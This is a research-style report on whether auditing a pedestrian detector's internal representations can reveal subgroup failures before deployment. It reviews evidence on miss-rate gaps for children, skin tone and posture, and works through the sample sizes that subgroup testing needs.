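# Can auditing a model's internal representations find subgroup failures before deployment? The case of pedestrian detection

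## What is being asked, and what would count as finding a failure earlier?

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding every person in a street image and marking where each one is. Automatic emergency brakes and self-driving cars depend on it. The programs that do this, called detectors, are now deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the network on images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. A detector can do well on average and still miss people in one group far more often than others. Researchers have reported such gaps for children, among other groups. People who build or approve automatic brakes would want to know about these gaps before the car is on the road.

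Testers can compare the detector's final answers with the correct ones, separately for each group of people. Or they can examine the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, in the hope of finding a badly served group sooner or more dependably. Judging whether this works takes some care, because "sooner" and "more dependably" each have several meanings, and some of the methods that examine a network's internal numbers also use its final answers.

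### How a detector turns an image into scored boxes

An image enters a detector as a grid of pixel values. A stack of layers, the backbone, converts it into a series of grids, each with fewer positions but more numbers at each position. In ResNet-50, a common backbone, the four main stages end with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers per position. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) explains that early layers keep the fine detail that matters for small or half-hidden objects, while later layers carry information about what is in the scene. The numbers at an inner layer are the network's representation of the image at that layer, also called activations, features or an embedding.

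Further layers, called heads, turn the representation into a list of rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) assembled a generic pedestrian detector with three heads: one marks the likely centres of people, one estimates their height and one corrects their position. Several boxes often land on the same person, so most detectors then run non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box in each group of overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. Finally, the detector discards every box with a score below a chosen confidence threshold.

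Detectors differ in how they turn the representation into boxes. Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The first lays template boxes of several sizes and shapes over the representation, scores each for whether it contains an object, and adjusts its edges (*A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*, 2026). The second classifies and refines the resulting proposals. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes everywhere in a single pass. DETR and its descendants, which are built on transformers, output a set of boxes with no duplicates to remove. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a YOLO model that also avoids duplicates, using a head trained to output one box per object.

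These details matter to an audit because a detector can miss a person at several stages, and the final list of boxes doesn't show which stage caused the miss. The backbone may respond only weakly to a small figure in the dark. A head may score the figure just under the threshold. Non-maximum suppression may delete the box of someone standing close behind another pedestrian.

### From boxes to a miss rate

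To count misses, testers need a rule for deciding whether a predicted box has found a given person. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and real boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts a person as found if this ratio exceeds 50%. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers match the boxes. They sort the predicted boxes by confidence and, starting with the most confident, match each to the real box it overlaps most, provided the overlap is large enough. Any further predictions on a person already matched count as false alarms, and real boxes left unmatched count as misses.

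Under this rule, the same error in pixels matters more for a smaller person. If an adult's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left, the two boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together. The ratio is 0.6, so the adult counts as found. With the same 10-pixel error, a child's box of 20 by 50 pixels shares only 500 of 1,500 pixels with the predicted box, so the ratio is 0.33 and the child counts as missed.

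A subgroup's miss rate is the share of its members that the detector missed. It depends on the confidence threshold, since a stricter threshold discards more boxes and may discard more from one group than another. The gap between two groups can therefore change with the threshold, which is why Khoshkdahan and colleagues compute it at four thresholds.

The miss-rate gap is the miss rate of one subgroup minus that of its comparison group. Several papers call it the equal opportunity difference, but they don't all use the same sign. Khoshkdahan and colleagues subtract miss rates, so a positive number means that the detector misses the minority group more often. Li and colleagues subtract detection rates, so the same disadvantage gives a negative number. Both calculations leave out false alarms. A box drawn around a lamp post can't be assigned to a subgroup, because a lamp post has no age or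 sex.

An invented example shows how an average can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a test set holds 9,800 adults and 200 children, and the detector misses 980 of the adults (10%) and 80 of the children (40%). Its overall miss rate is 10.6%, barely above the rate for adults, even though the rate for children is 30 percentage points higher. After retraining, the detector misses 882 adults (9%) and 120 children (60%). The overall miss rate has dropped to 10.0%, so anyone looking only at that number would ship the new version, even though it misses more children.

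Passing a test of the overall failure rate is just as uninformative about subgroups. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of a system that fails on 15% of cases in one subgroup, three times the permitted rate, and on 2% of all other cases. The subgroup makes up 1% of cases. An audit that measures only the overall failure rate on 400 cases passes this system with probability 0.849.

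Any miss rate also depends on which pedestrians are counted. Many evaluations use a "reasonable subset", which Li and colleagues define as pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Feifel and colleagues object that the standard filters can exclude a person standing directly in front of the car.

### Two ways to audit

Output-level testing compares a model's final predictions with the correct answers, either in total or by subgroup. A subgroup, also called a slice, is a set of test cases that share a property a person can name, such as children at night. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) calls testing by subgroup disaggregated evaluation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, has a typical plan. Engineers from outside the development team measure accuracy on images held back from development,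 once for the whole set and once for each of eight slices, some chosen for fairness. The method is simple and its results are easy to explain, but people have to think of the slices beforehand and mark which pedestrians belong to them.

A representation-level audit is any check based on a model's internal activations, whether or not it also uses the model's errors. These methods have quite different requirements and fall into four families.

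Slice discovery is an automated search for groups on which a model does badly, with no group labels given in advance. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes turning each image into a representation, reducing its dimensions if necessary, clustering the results, and ranking the clusters by how badly the model performs on them. Some methods use the model's errors earlier, during clustering. *DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), for example, fits clusters to the representation, the model's predictions and the correct answers together. Both *DOMINO* and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) also require clusters to be coherent, meaning that a person should be able to see what the members share, because a random handful of the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100% but nothing in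 common.

Slice discovery still involves much of output testing. The tester needs the correct answer for every image and counts errors, but uses the model's representation in place of a list of groups. Slice discovery therefore differs from ordinary subgroup testing partly in degree, and its success is not evidence that activations alone would have revealed the failure.

This applies even more when the representation comes from another model. Olesen and colleagues cluster in the inner layer of the classifier under test, so as to use only information available to its final layer. Domino takes its representation from models like CLIP, a separate network that places images and captions of similar meaning close together, which makes it possible to describe a cluster in words. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, also use CLIP, and subtract the average embedding of each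 class so that the clusters reflect the surroundings more than the main object. Such an audit may well find a weak group, but it doesn't examine the inside of the model under test. It is in substance output testing with automatically generated groups, and it cannot settle whether the detector's own layers hold an early sign of failure.

Coverage checks test whether a group falls in a part of the representation where the developers have little or no data. In *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction*, O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) divide the space into regions with a decision tree fitted to the outcomes of labelled test images, and record the range of values those images cover in each region. They treat a new, unlabelled image outside that range as untested and its outcome as unknown. A simpler check would measure only the distance to the training data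 and would need no test outcomes. With either check, thin coverage is a reason for suspicion but does not establish a failure, because a detector may still work well on people unlike those in the data.

An introspection monitor is a second, smaller model that takes a detector's activations and predicts whether the detector is failing. To train theirs, Keser and Knoll fix the detector, run it on images it has not trained on, mark each image as an error if the detector missed anything in it, and train the monitor to predict that mark from the activations. Once trained, the monitor needs no labels. One reason to use activations is that the detector may produce no candidate box for a missed person, and so no low score that could signal the miss, as Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM*. Subgroup audits are difficult with this kind of monitor because it flags whole frames, and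 a missed van triggers the same alarm as a missed child. Testers would have to compare alarms across many frames with and without children, and account for everything else that differs between those frames.

The remaining family of methods looks for particular properties in the activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of activations passed through a function that turns it into a probability. If a probe can tell children from adults using a detector's inner layer, the layer carries that distinction, but the detector may not use it, as *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) stresses when describing the method. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) distinguishes perceptual failures, where a probe cannot recover the information from the last layer, from cognitive failures, where the information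 is there and the model still answers wrongly.

A probe can find only the concepts someone has chosen to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find features without choosing them in advance. They convert an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f(x), nearly all of them zero, from which a decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂. The training objective, as given in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. Single features may then correspond to things a person can recognise. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats them as hypotheses to test by experiment, which seems right.

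What each kind of audit demands from human annotators differs more than the shared label suggests:

| Audit | Correct answers to build it | Correct answers for new images | Group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery | Yes | Yes, to measure the error rate | None, but a person must name each cluster |
| Coverage check | Only if the map records test outcomes | No | To ask about a particular group |
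| Introspection monitor | Yes, with many misses among them | No | To compare alarms between groups |
| Probe | No | No | Yes, if the property is group membership |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | No | To tie a feature to a group |

### What "earlier" and "more reliably" could mean

"Earlier" can mean at an earlier stage of development. An audit that works on a backbone before the detection heads exist, or on a half-trained detector, leaves more time for repairs. Its advantage over ordinary testing is smaller when the half-trained detector already has heads, because the detector then produces boxes and testers can count its misses.

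"Earlier" can also mean before anyone has labelled the errors. A developer taking a detector to a new city can record plenty of footage in a day, but drawing boxes around the pedestrians takes far longer. An audit that runs on the raw footage could give the developer warning before the labels are ready. A monitor looks attractive here, provided that someone has already labelled the misses used to train it.

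"Earlier" can also mean with fewer examples of the group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that the standard approach, computing results separately for each group, soon produces very small samples, and that in practice testers leave out the smallest groups or merge them into an "other" category. If activations revealed a weakness with 20 children when counting missed detections takes 200, that would be a real gain. A fair comparison has to count every case that people annotated for each method's audit, whether with correct answers, group membership or both.

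"More reliably" can also mean different things. It may mean that an audit finds more of the weaknesses that exist. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) measures this with a discovery rate, the share of truly weak groups that the reported clusters sufficiently cover. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) lists three explanations that would produce the same clean report: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to show either way.

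An audit may also raise fewer false alarms. Plumb and colleagues measure these with the false discovery rate, the share of reported clusters that belong to no truly weak group. Computing it requires a complete list of the model's weaknesses, which nobody has for a real detector, so they make artificial images and plant the weaknesses themselves. They also warn that a method that searches for errors can mislead its user. If a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, the method may return only the other 10%, and the user concludes that the classifier always fails on such pictures. The safeguard is to name the group, collect new examples of it and count the errors, so the audit ends with an output test.

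Lastly, an audit should give the same result when repeated. Many clustering methods start from random values, as does the training of monitors and sparse autoencoders, so a second run on the same detector and images may produce different groups, alarms or features. Counting misses on a fixed test set avoids this problem, but the result changes when the testers draw a new sample of pedestrians, and it can change a lot if the subgroup is small.

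## Which pedestrians do detectors miss more often, and how firm is the evidence?

Most evidence on these gaps comes from testing the outputs of research detectors on public sets of street photographs. Researchers can use such a gap to test audits of internal representations only if the gap is real, and some published gaps have held up much better than others. The studies from 2019 to 2024 are outdated because they tested older detectors. The largest study, on posture, is from 2025.

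### Children

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) analyses the published results of 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, which contains photographs of people in streets and other urban places. Brandão labelled everyone in the test images by age and gender. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 best methods, which had miss rates below 30%. The average gap was 4 percentage points over all the methods and 7 points over the best 24, where children's miss rate was 1.4 times that of adults.

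This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The test set held 589 people, of whom about 41 (7%) were children. Missing one more child raises the children's miss rate by about 2.4 points, so the average gap of 4 points amounts to fewer than two children. The significance test (p = 0.043) treats the methods as separate evidence, although all of them may have failed on the same few children. Only two of the methods were deep networks. Brandão also concedes that a single annotator labelled the data and that the photographs did not show driving situations.

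Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, an earlier version of the journal article *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They tested eight deep-learning detectors, four general-purpose and four specialised for pedestrians, on 8,311 images recorded from vehicles. The images came from CityPersons, BDD100K, and the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons. Two annotators labelled age independently, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The final labels covered the ages of 20,115 people, 591 of them children.

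On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points. All eight missed children more often, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The table gives the figures for each detector, with those for skin tone in the last column.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap, children minus adults | Gap, darker minus lighter skin |
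|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 | −1.41 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 29.97 | −3.90 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 | −2.62 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.44 | −2.17 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.85 | +1.43 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 | +3.39 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 12.95 | +1.94 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 | −0.21 |

Cascade R-CNN has the lowest miss rate for adults and one of the lowest for children, but it misses children five times as often as adults. PRNet has the highest miss rate of the eight detectors for both groups, yet it misses children only 1.4 times as often as adults. Choosing a detector by the ratio between the two miss rates, or even by the gap in percentage points, could therefore lead to one that misses more children.

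The evidence that darkness widens the gap between children and adults calls for the same caution. From day to night, the average miss rate for children rose from 41.25% to 63.20%, and the gap widened from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points. But while RetinaNet's gap grew from 29 to 43 points, CSP's shrank from 18 to 13 because CSP also missed 63% of adults at night. The night figures also come from only about 70 children, nearly all from EuroCity Persons.

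Gender made little difference by comparison. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men overall, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was almost zero by day but 3.37 percentage points at night, when all eight detectors missed women more often. The night gap was statistically significant for six of them.

### Is it childhood or height?

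A child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and detectors do badly on small figures. Li and colleagues plotted bounding-box sizes and found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. They think this may explain why detectors miss children more often than adults. Size is therefore a confounder, and comparing all children with all adults mixes its effect with any effect of age itself.

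Differences in how tall people appear in the image can by themselves produce a large gap between the miss rates for children and adults. Suppose a detector misses half of all people under 80 pixels tall and a tenth of everyone taller, whatever their age. If 70% of the children and 30% of the adults in the test set are under 80 pixels, it will miss 38% of the children and 22% of the adults, a gap of 16 points.

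Comparing the children with a random subsample of the adults would address the concern that the result might come from having so many more adults than children, but it would not correct for pedestrians' size in the image. If testers in the invented case discard adults at random, about 30% of the remaining adults will still be under 80 pixels, and the detector will still miss about 22% of them.

Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height, or including pixel height in a statistical model of the misses, would help show whether detectors have trouble with something about children other than their size, such as their proportions or movements. But a 1.1-metre child standing 10 metres from the camera is as tall in the image as a 1.76-metre adult at 16 metres, so matching by pixel height does not show who is safer in front of the car. For that, testers should compare children and adults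 at the same distance and not adjust for height, because a child's smaller size is part of the danger.

If size accounts for the whole detection gap between children and adults, testers can find the weakness by sorting the labelled boxes by height, without age labels or examining the network's internals. In that case, a cluster of children found by auditing activations may be only a cluster of small boxes.

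Brandão tried to separate the two effects by counting only people who were near the camera and mostly unobstructed. A gap remained, but the sample included so few children that this is weak evidence.

Simulation gives researchers more control. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) used the driving simulator Carla to fill a town with one type of pedestrian at a time, collecting roughly 1,000 images per run. They varied the fog and tested DETR, a transformer-based detector. Skin tone and gender made little difference, but DETR did worse on pedestrians with small bodies, which represented children.

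They then divided the results by bounding-box area, as a stand-in for distance. Among the pedestrians closest to the car, the difference between small and large bodies disappeared, as would be expected if detectors struggle with children mainly because they appear small. But the comparison measured the detector's confidence in people it had already found, so it cannot show that the gap in misses disappears too. Each body-size group also had only three character models, from a catalogue of 50 that the researchers could not easily alter.

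It is well established that detectors miss children more often than adults in ordinary street images. We don't know how much of this gap would remain if children and adults were compared at the same pixel height, but I expect a good part of it would disappear.

### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K, a set of American driving images, into a lighter-skinned group (Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3) and a darker-skinned group (types 4 to 6). Dermatologists devised the Fitzpatrick scale to describe how easily skin burns in the sun.

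In a first trial on pedestrians of all sizes, even a single annotator labelled the same person's skin tone differently on different occasions, so Wilson and colleagues kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. For the training images, three paid online workers judged each person, and a label counted if two of them agreed. This gave 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

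The researchers scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and rises when a detector finds more of the people and ranks its correct boxes above its false alarms. On the validation images, eight versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN averaged 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people when a predicted box had to overlap the real one by 75% to count as correct. Under the usual 50% rule, the averages were 92.0% and 91.4%. This suggests the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. A less accurate box may spoil an estimate of where someone is standing, but the detector has still found the person.

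Wilson and colleagues looked for the cause of the strict-rule gap. Removing partly hidden people did not close it; the averages became 74.6% for lighter-skinned people and 62.1% for darker-skinned people. Darkness did not explain the gap either. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the daytime gap was similar to the gap across all hours, and at night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, though the night images contained only 15 of them. Giving darker-skinned pedestrians more weight in training raised both groups' scores but still left a gap of 5 to 6 points.

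By their own calculation, their sample was far too small to confirm a gap of 5 points. So they also ran the eight ready-made models on the larger set of training images, which those models had not been trained on. The gap almost vanished, with the models scoring 62.0% on lighter-skinned and 62.2% on darker-skinned people under the strict rule. When they excluded partly hidden people, a gap of 3.5 points returned. They report this in an appendix and conclude that either sampling error or some large difference between the two sets of images must be responsible. In the body of the paper, however, they write that the pattern persists on the training set.

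Later papers have sometimes misreported the finding. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for example, cite it as 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. That figure matches the gap across all times of day for the detector trained on BDD100K, but at night precision was higher for darker-skinned people.

#### How the larger study's result changed

The first version of the study by Li and colleagues, published in August 2023 as *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detectors did worse on darker-skinned pedestrians than on lighter-skinned ones. In the press release *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), King's College London put the difference at just over 7.5% and named the shortage of darker-skinned people in training images as a major cause.

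The press release gave no figures for individual detectors. The average gap across the eight detectors could come from a modest gap in all of them or a very large gap in a few, so readers could not tell from the average alone whether detectors in general had this weakness.

In the revised version, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people, so the overall gap shrank to 0.44 percentage points and reversed direction. The last column of the table shows that all four general-purpose detectors now missed lighter-skinned people more often, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often. The overall gap is small partly because these differences cancel.

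The two versions list different backbones for some of the general-purpose detectors. A different backbone can change a miss rate, so this may be why the figure changed, but Li and colleagues do not discuss the earlier figure in the revision or explain the change. The revision's introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, just before giving the gap as 0.44 points. The result at night changed too. According to King's College London, the bias against darker-skinned people increased significantly in dim images, but in the revision the detectors missed lighter-skinned people 3.16 points more often at night.

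The two research groups also do not provide independent evidence. Li and colleagues have skin-tone labels for 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, exactly the numbers in the training set that Wilson and colleagues had labelled. The 2019 gap did not persist on that set. Under the 50% rule, the models of Wilson and colleagues scored 90.7% on its lighter-skinned people and 93.2% on its darker-skinned people. This fits the revised finding that general-purpose detectors do slightly better on the darker-skinned group, although average precision and miss rate are different measures. The 2023 analysis covered the same pedestrians as the 2019 one, though it looked at the time like confirmation on fresh data. After the revision, the two analyses roughly agree that there is little difference by skin tone.

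Newer data have not settled whether detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. Pathiraja and colleagues ran DETR on FACET, a collection of 32,000 images with 50,000 labelled people, whose skin tones annotators had rated on a ten-step scale. The detector generally found lighter-skinned people more often. This advantage remained when the researchers drew 1,000 images for each skin tone, so the small number of darker-skinned people does not explain it. But when they then kept only the images in which all labelled people had the same skin tone, the detector found darker-skinned people more often, though with less confidence.

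They suspect that the mix of people in a picture affects how the detector distributes its boxes. That is possible, but the filter may also have changed the kind of picture, for instance by removing crowds. If the choice of images can reverse the gap, neither direction should be treated as a property of the detector.

### Posture and hidden limbs

Human annotators have to label age and skin tone, which keeps the samples small. Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoided this by computing their groups from existing annotations. The dataset they used, an extension of EuroCity Persons, records the positions of 17 points on each body, such as knees and elbows, whether each point is hidden, and which way the person is facing. They used these annotations to group 194,909 people, each more than 60 pixels tall, from 31 European cities.

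They counted a person's legs as aligned if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together. Such people are often standing still. An elbow counted as bent at 90 degrees or more. They tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025, one of which had extra training on pedestrians.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with aligned legs than for people with their legs apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow. For people seen from the side, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people with their backs to it. The side-view result is concerning because drivers usually see people crossing the road from the side.

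Hidden body parts mattered more. A hidden ankle, knee or hip was associated with a miss rate 21.1 percentage points higher on average, compared with 12.2 for arm and shoulder joints and 4.7 for points on the head. These figures don't isolate the effect of a single joint, because a parked car that hides a person's ankle usually hides the knees as well.

Size could distort these comparisons too, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated them on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half of the sample. Every gap kept its direction. The leg gap changed by 0.11 points and the elbow gap by 0.62. They call the effect of size negligible, which is fair for the legs but understates the effect on body orientation, where the original 3.0-point difference between front and side views changed by 1.21 points. The check is also coarse, since people of 115 and 500 pixels both count as large. Still, the study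 of children by Li and colleagues has no comparable check.

With nearly 200,000 people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two rates that does not grow with the sample:

h = 2(arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The average for the legs was 0.16. The same formula gives about 0.43 for the average miss rates for children and adults from Li and colleagues. However firm the evidence for the posture gap is, that gap is much smaller than the one between children and adults.

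The gaps also vary between detectors. The F2DNet detector's leg gap grew from 2.9 to 10.8 points when the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.75. For the small version of YOLOv12, at a threshold of 0.75, extra training on pedestrian images cut the leg gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5. A developer who measured only the leg gap would have seen fairness improve and missed the wider gap between views.

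The researchers checked the automatic labels by looking at random examples, but they don't report an error rate. They also note that a flat image can hide a bend towards or away from the camera. People who stand still may also differ from walkers in other ways, such as waiting in groups at a kerb, where they partly hide one another. The study establishes that detectors miss people with aligned legs more often, but not that the position of their legs is the cause.

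### Other sensors, and cars on the road

All of these studies concern cameras. Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, compared three camera detectors with three LiDAR detectors on nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. They counted a pedestrian as found if the predicted position was within two metres of the real one. The camera detectors missed 43 to 48% of the pedestrians and the LiDAR detectors 15 to 37%.

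Kuznietsov and colleagues related the misses to properties of the person and the scene, first one property at a time and then with a random forest, a statistical model that handles many properties together. For the camera detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion mattered most. This gives some support to the view that size has much to do with why detectors miss children. For the LiDAR detectors, distance mattered less and what the person was doing mattered more. They missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were moving.

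This resembles the finding about aligned legs, though the resemblance may be accidental, since camera images and point clouds are very different inputs. The result still suggests that adding LiDAR would not automatically protect a person standing still. The analysis included children as a category, but Kuznietsov and colleagues discuss no separate result for them, so we don't know whether LiDAR narrows the age gap. Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in words, may one day replace the separate detector in some cars, and researchers have only begun to measure whether these models miss some groups more often.

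None of these studies tested a car that people can buy. Jie Zhang, one of the researchers behind the study of eight detectors, told King's College London that manufacturers do not release the details of their software. Zhang was still "quite sure" that commercial systems have the same biases, because they usually build on the same open-source systems. That suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The skin-tone result changed substantially between versions of the study even though the named detectors were the same, and a manufacturer may also use different training data, thresholds and sensors.

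A detector also has several chances to find each pedestrian because, as Brandão points out, the same pedestrian appears in many images as the car approaches. No one can work out a car's failure rate from the figures for single images, because misses in successive images are not independent. Whatever hides a child in one image probably hides the same child in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that misses 44% of children and 24% of adults in a single image would miss 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults in five images running. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 1.5, while the ratio would grow from about 2 to about 20.

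Tests on a track avoid this difficulty, since they measure whether the car brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has tested how automatic brakes on production cars respond to a pedestrian dummy in reflective clothing, and found that such clothing can make some of them fail. A test like this covers everything from the sensor to the brakes, and the testers can change the clothing while keeping the dummy, road and speed the same. But repeated runs with one dummy do not give a miss rate for a group of real people, and when the car fails to brake, outsiders cannot tell whether the detector missed the dummy or later software discarded the detection. This evidence therefore does not show how large the gaps by age, posture and skin tone are in the systems on the road.

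### Which gaps make good test cases?

Testing an audit requires a weakness that certainly exists, and preferably one that simpler methods would not reveal just as well. By this standard, the best test case is that detectors miss children more often than adults. The gap is large, every detector that Li and colleagues studied had it, and simulation results support it. An audit that cannot find this gap is not worth much, but finding it counts in the audit's favor only if the audit does better than sorting people by pixel height. Anyone who uses this case should therefore include that comparison.

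Posture comes second because the gaps are smaller and come from one dataset and one group of researchers. But the sample is more than 300 times the number of labelled children, the labels required no human effort, and the main gaps remain after a rough check for size. This makes posture the better case for measuring how many examples an audit needs, because testers can give the audit a small part of the sample and check its answer against the rest.

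Skin tone ranks last because the direction of the gap is uncertain. That makes it a poor test of whether an audit finds real failures, but it might work better as a test for false alarms. If an audit reports a large skin-tone gap in one of these detectors, the gap should be reproducible on pedestrians outside the 3,513 that both studies used.

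## How small a subgroup can output testing resolve?

Testers see only a sample of the pedestrians a car will meet, so the miss rate they measure differs by chance from the detector's long-run rate. This error hardly matters with several thousand adults, but with a few dozen children it can be as large as the gap between child and adult miss rates that the testers are looking for. Testers can estimate the error, and the number of people they need, before anyone labels an image.

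### The margin of error on one miss rate

If a detector misses m of the n people in a subgroup, its miss rate is p = m/n. A 95% confidence interval is a range around p. If testers drew new samples again and again and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the long-run rate. The score interval is a version that works reasonably well for small groups:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

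Li and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN missed 33.80% of children at night, which matches 24 of 71 children. For these counts, the formula gives a range of 23.9% to 45.4%. The same detector missed 7.34% of adults at night, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the size of the gap is much less certain. Anything from about 17 to 38 percentage points fits the data. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many children.

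The calculation also treats the children as independent, though children often walk together and a parked van can hide two at once. If the children came in pairs, and the outcomes within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, the 71 children would carry about as much information as 47 independent ones. The interval would then run from 22% to 48%.

### How many people a comparison needs

To compare two groups, testers choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. For true miss rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

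n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The miss rates in the table come from the study by Li and colleagues, with rounding.

| Comparison | Miss rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults, average of eight detectors | 44% and 24% | 85 |
| Lighter- and darker-skinned people, Faster R-CNN | 6% and 3% | 750 |
| Women and men, average of eight detectors | 21.5% and 20.3% | 18,000 |

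Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, even rounding matters. With Faster R-CNN's exact rates of 5.91% and 3.30%, the required sample size rises from 750 to about 1,000. Li and colleagues found no significant overall difference by gender, but with their labels for 7,265 women and 8,805 men, a test of a single detector would miss a true gap of the size in the last row slightly more than half the time.

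Street images contain many adults, which makes the adult miss rate easier to estimate precisely. If that rate is known almost exactly and is 24%, about 50 children are enough to detect a miss rate of 44% among children. With 20 children, the smallest gap that testing can reliably detect is about 31 percentage points. It falls to about 16 points with 71 children and about 9 with 200.

Roy and colleagues make this calculation for every group in their audit of clinical risk models, which they run on artificial patient records. The largest gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not statistically significant in any of 16 disease tasks. But the smallest gap these groups could reliably reveal was 0.33, so the result does not rule out an age gap. An auditor who reports "no significant difference" should always report the smallest detectable gap too.

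Wilson and colleagues made a similar calculation for skin tone in 2019, using a more cautious formula. They put the margin of error at √(ln(k/δ)/n), where k is the number of models, δ the accepted risk of error and n the number of people. For one model and a 5% risk, the margin is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the 100 darker-skinned people in their validation set, and 0.09 for the 387 lighter-skinned people, though the paper reports 0.08. They concluded that confirming a gap of 0.05 in average precision would take 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

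Those numbers are on the high side because the formula makes almost no assumptions about how the scores vary. If average precision behaved like a simple proportion, the ordinary formula would give about 1,500 people per group to distinguish 60% from 55%. That is still 15 times the number of darker-skinned people in the study.

### How intersections empty the cells

Each further property makes the subgroup smaller. Of the 591 children in the study by Li and colleagues, only 71 appear in night images, and 68 of those are in EuroCity Persons, which has no skin-tone labels. That leaves about three children at night in BDD100K, the only one of their datasets with such labels. Darker-skinned people make up 22% of those with a skin-tone label, so the expected number of darker-skinned children at night is less than one. The number actually labelled may well be zero, because only people with large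 bounding boxes have a skin-tone label.

Three children are too few to estimate a detector's miss rate precisely. The interval for that rate would run from 44% to 100% if the detector missed all three, and from 0% to 56% if it found them all.

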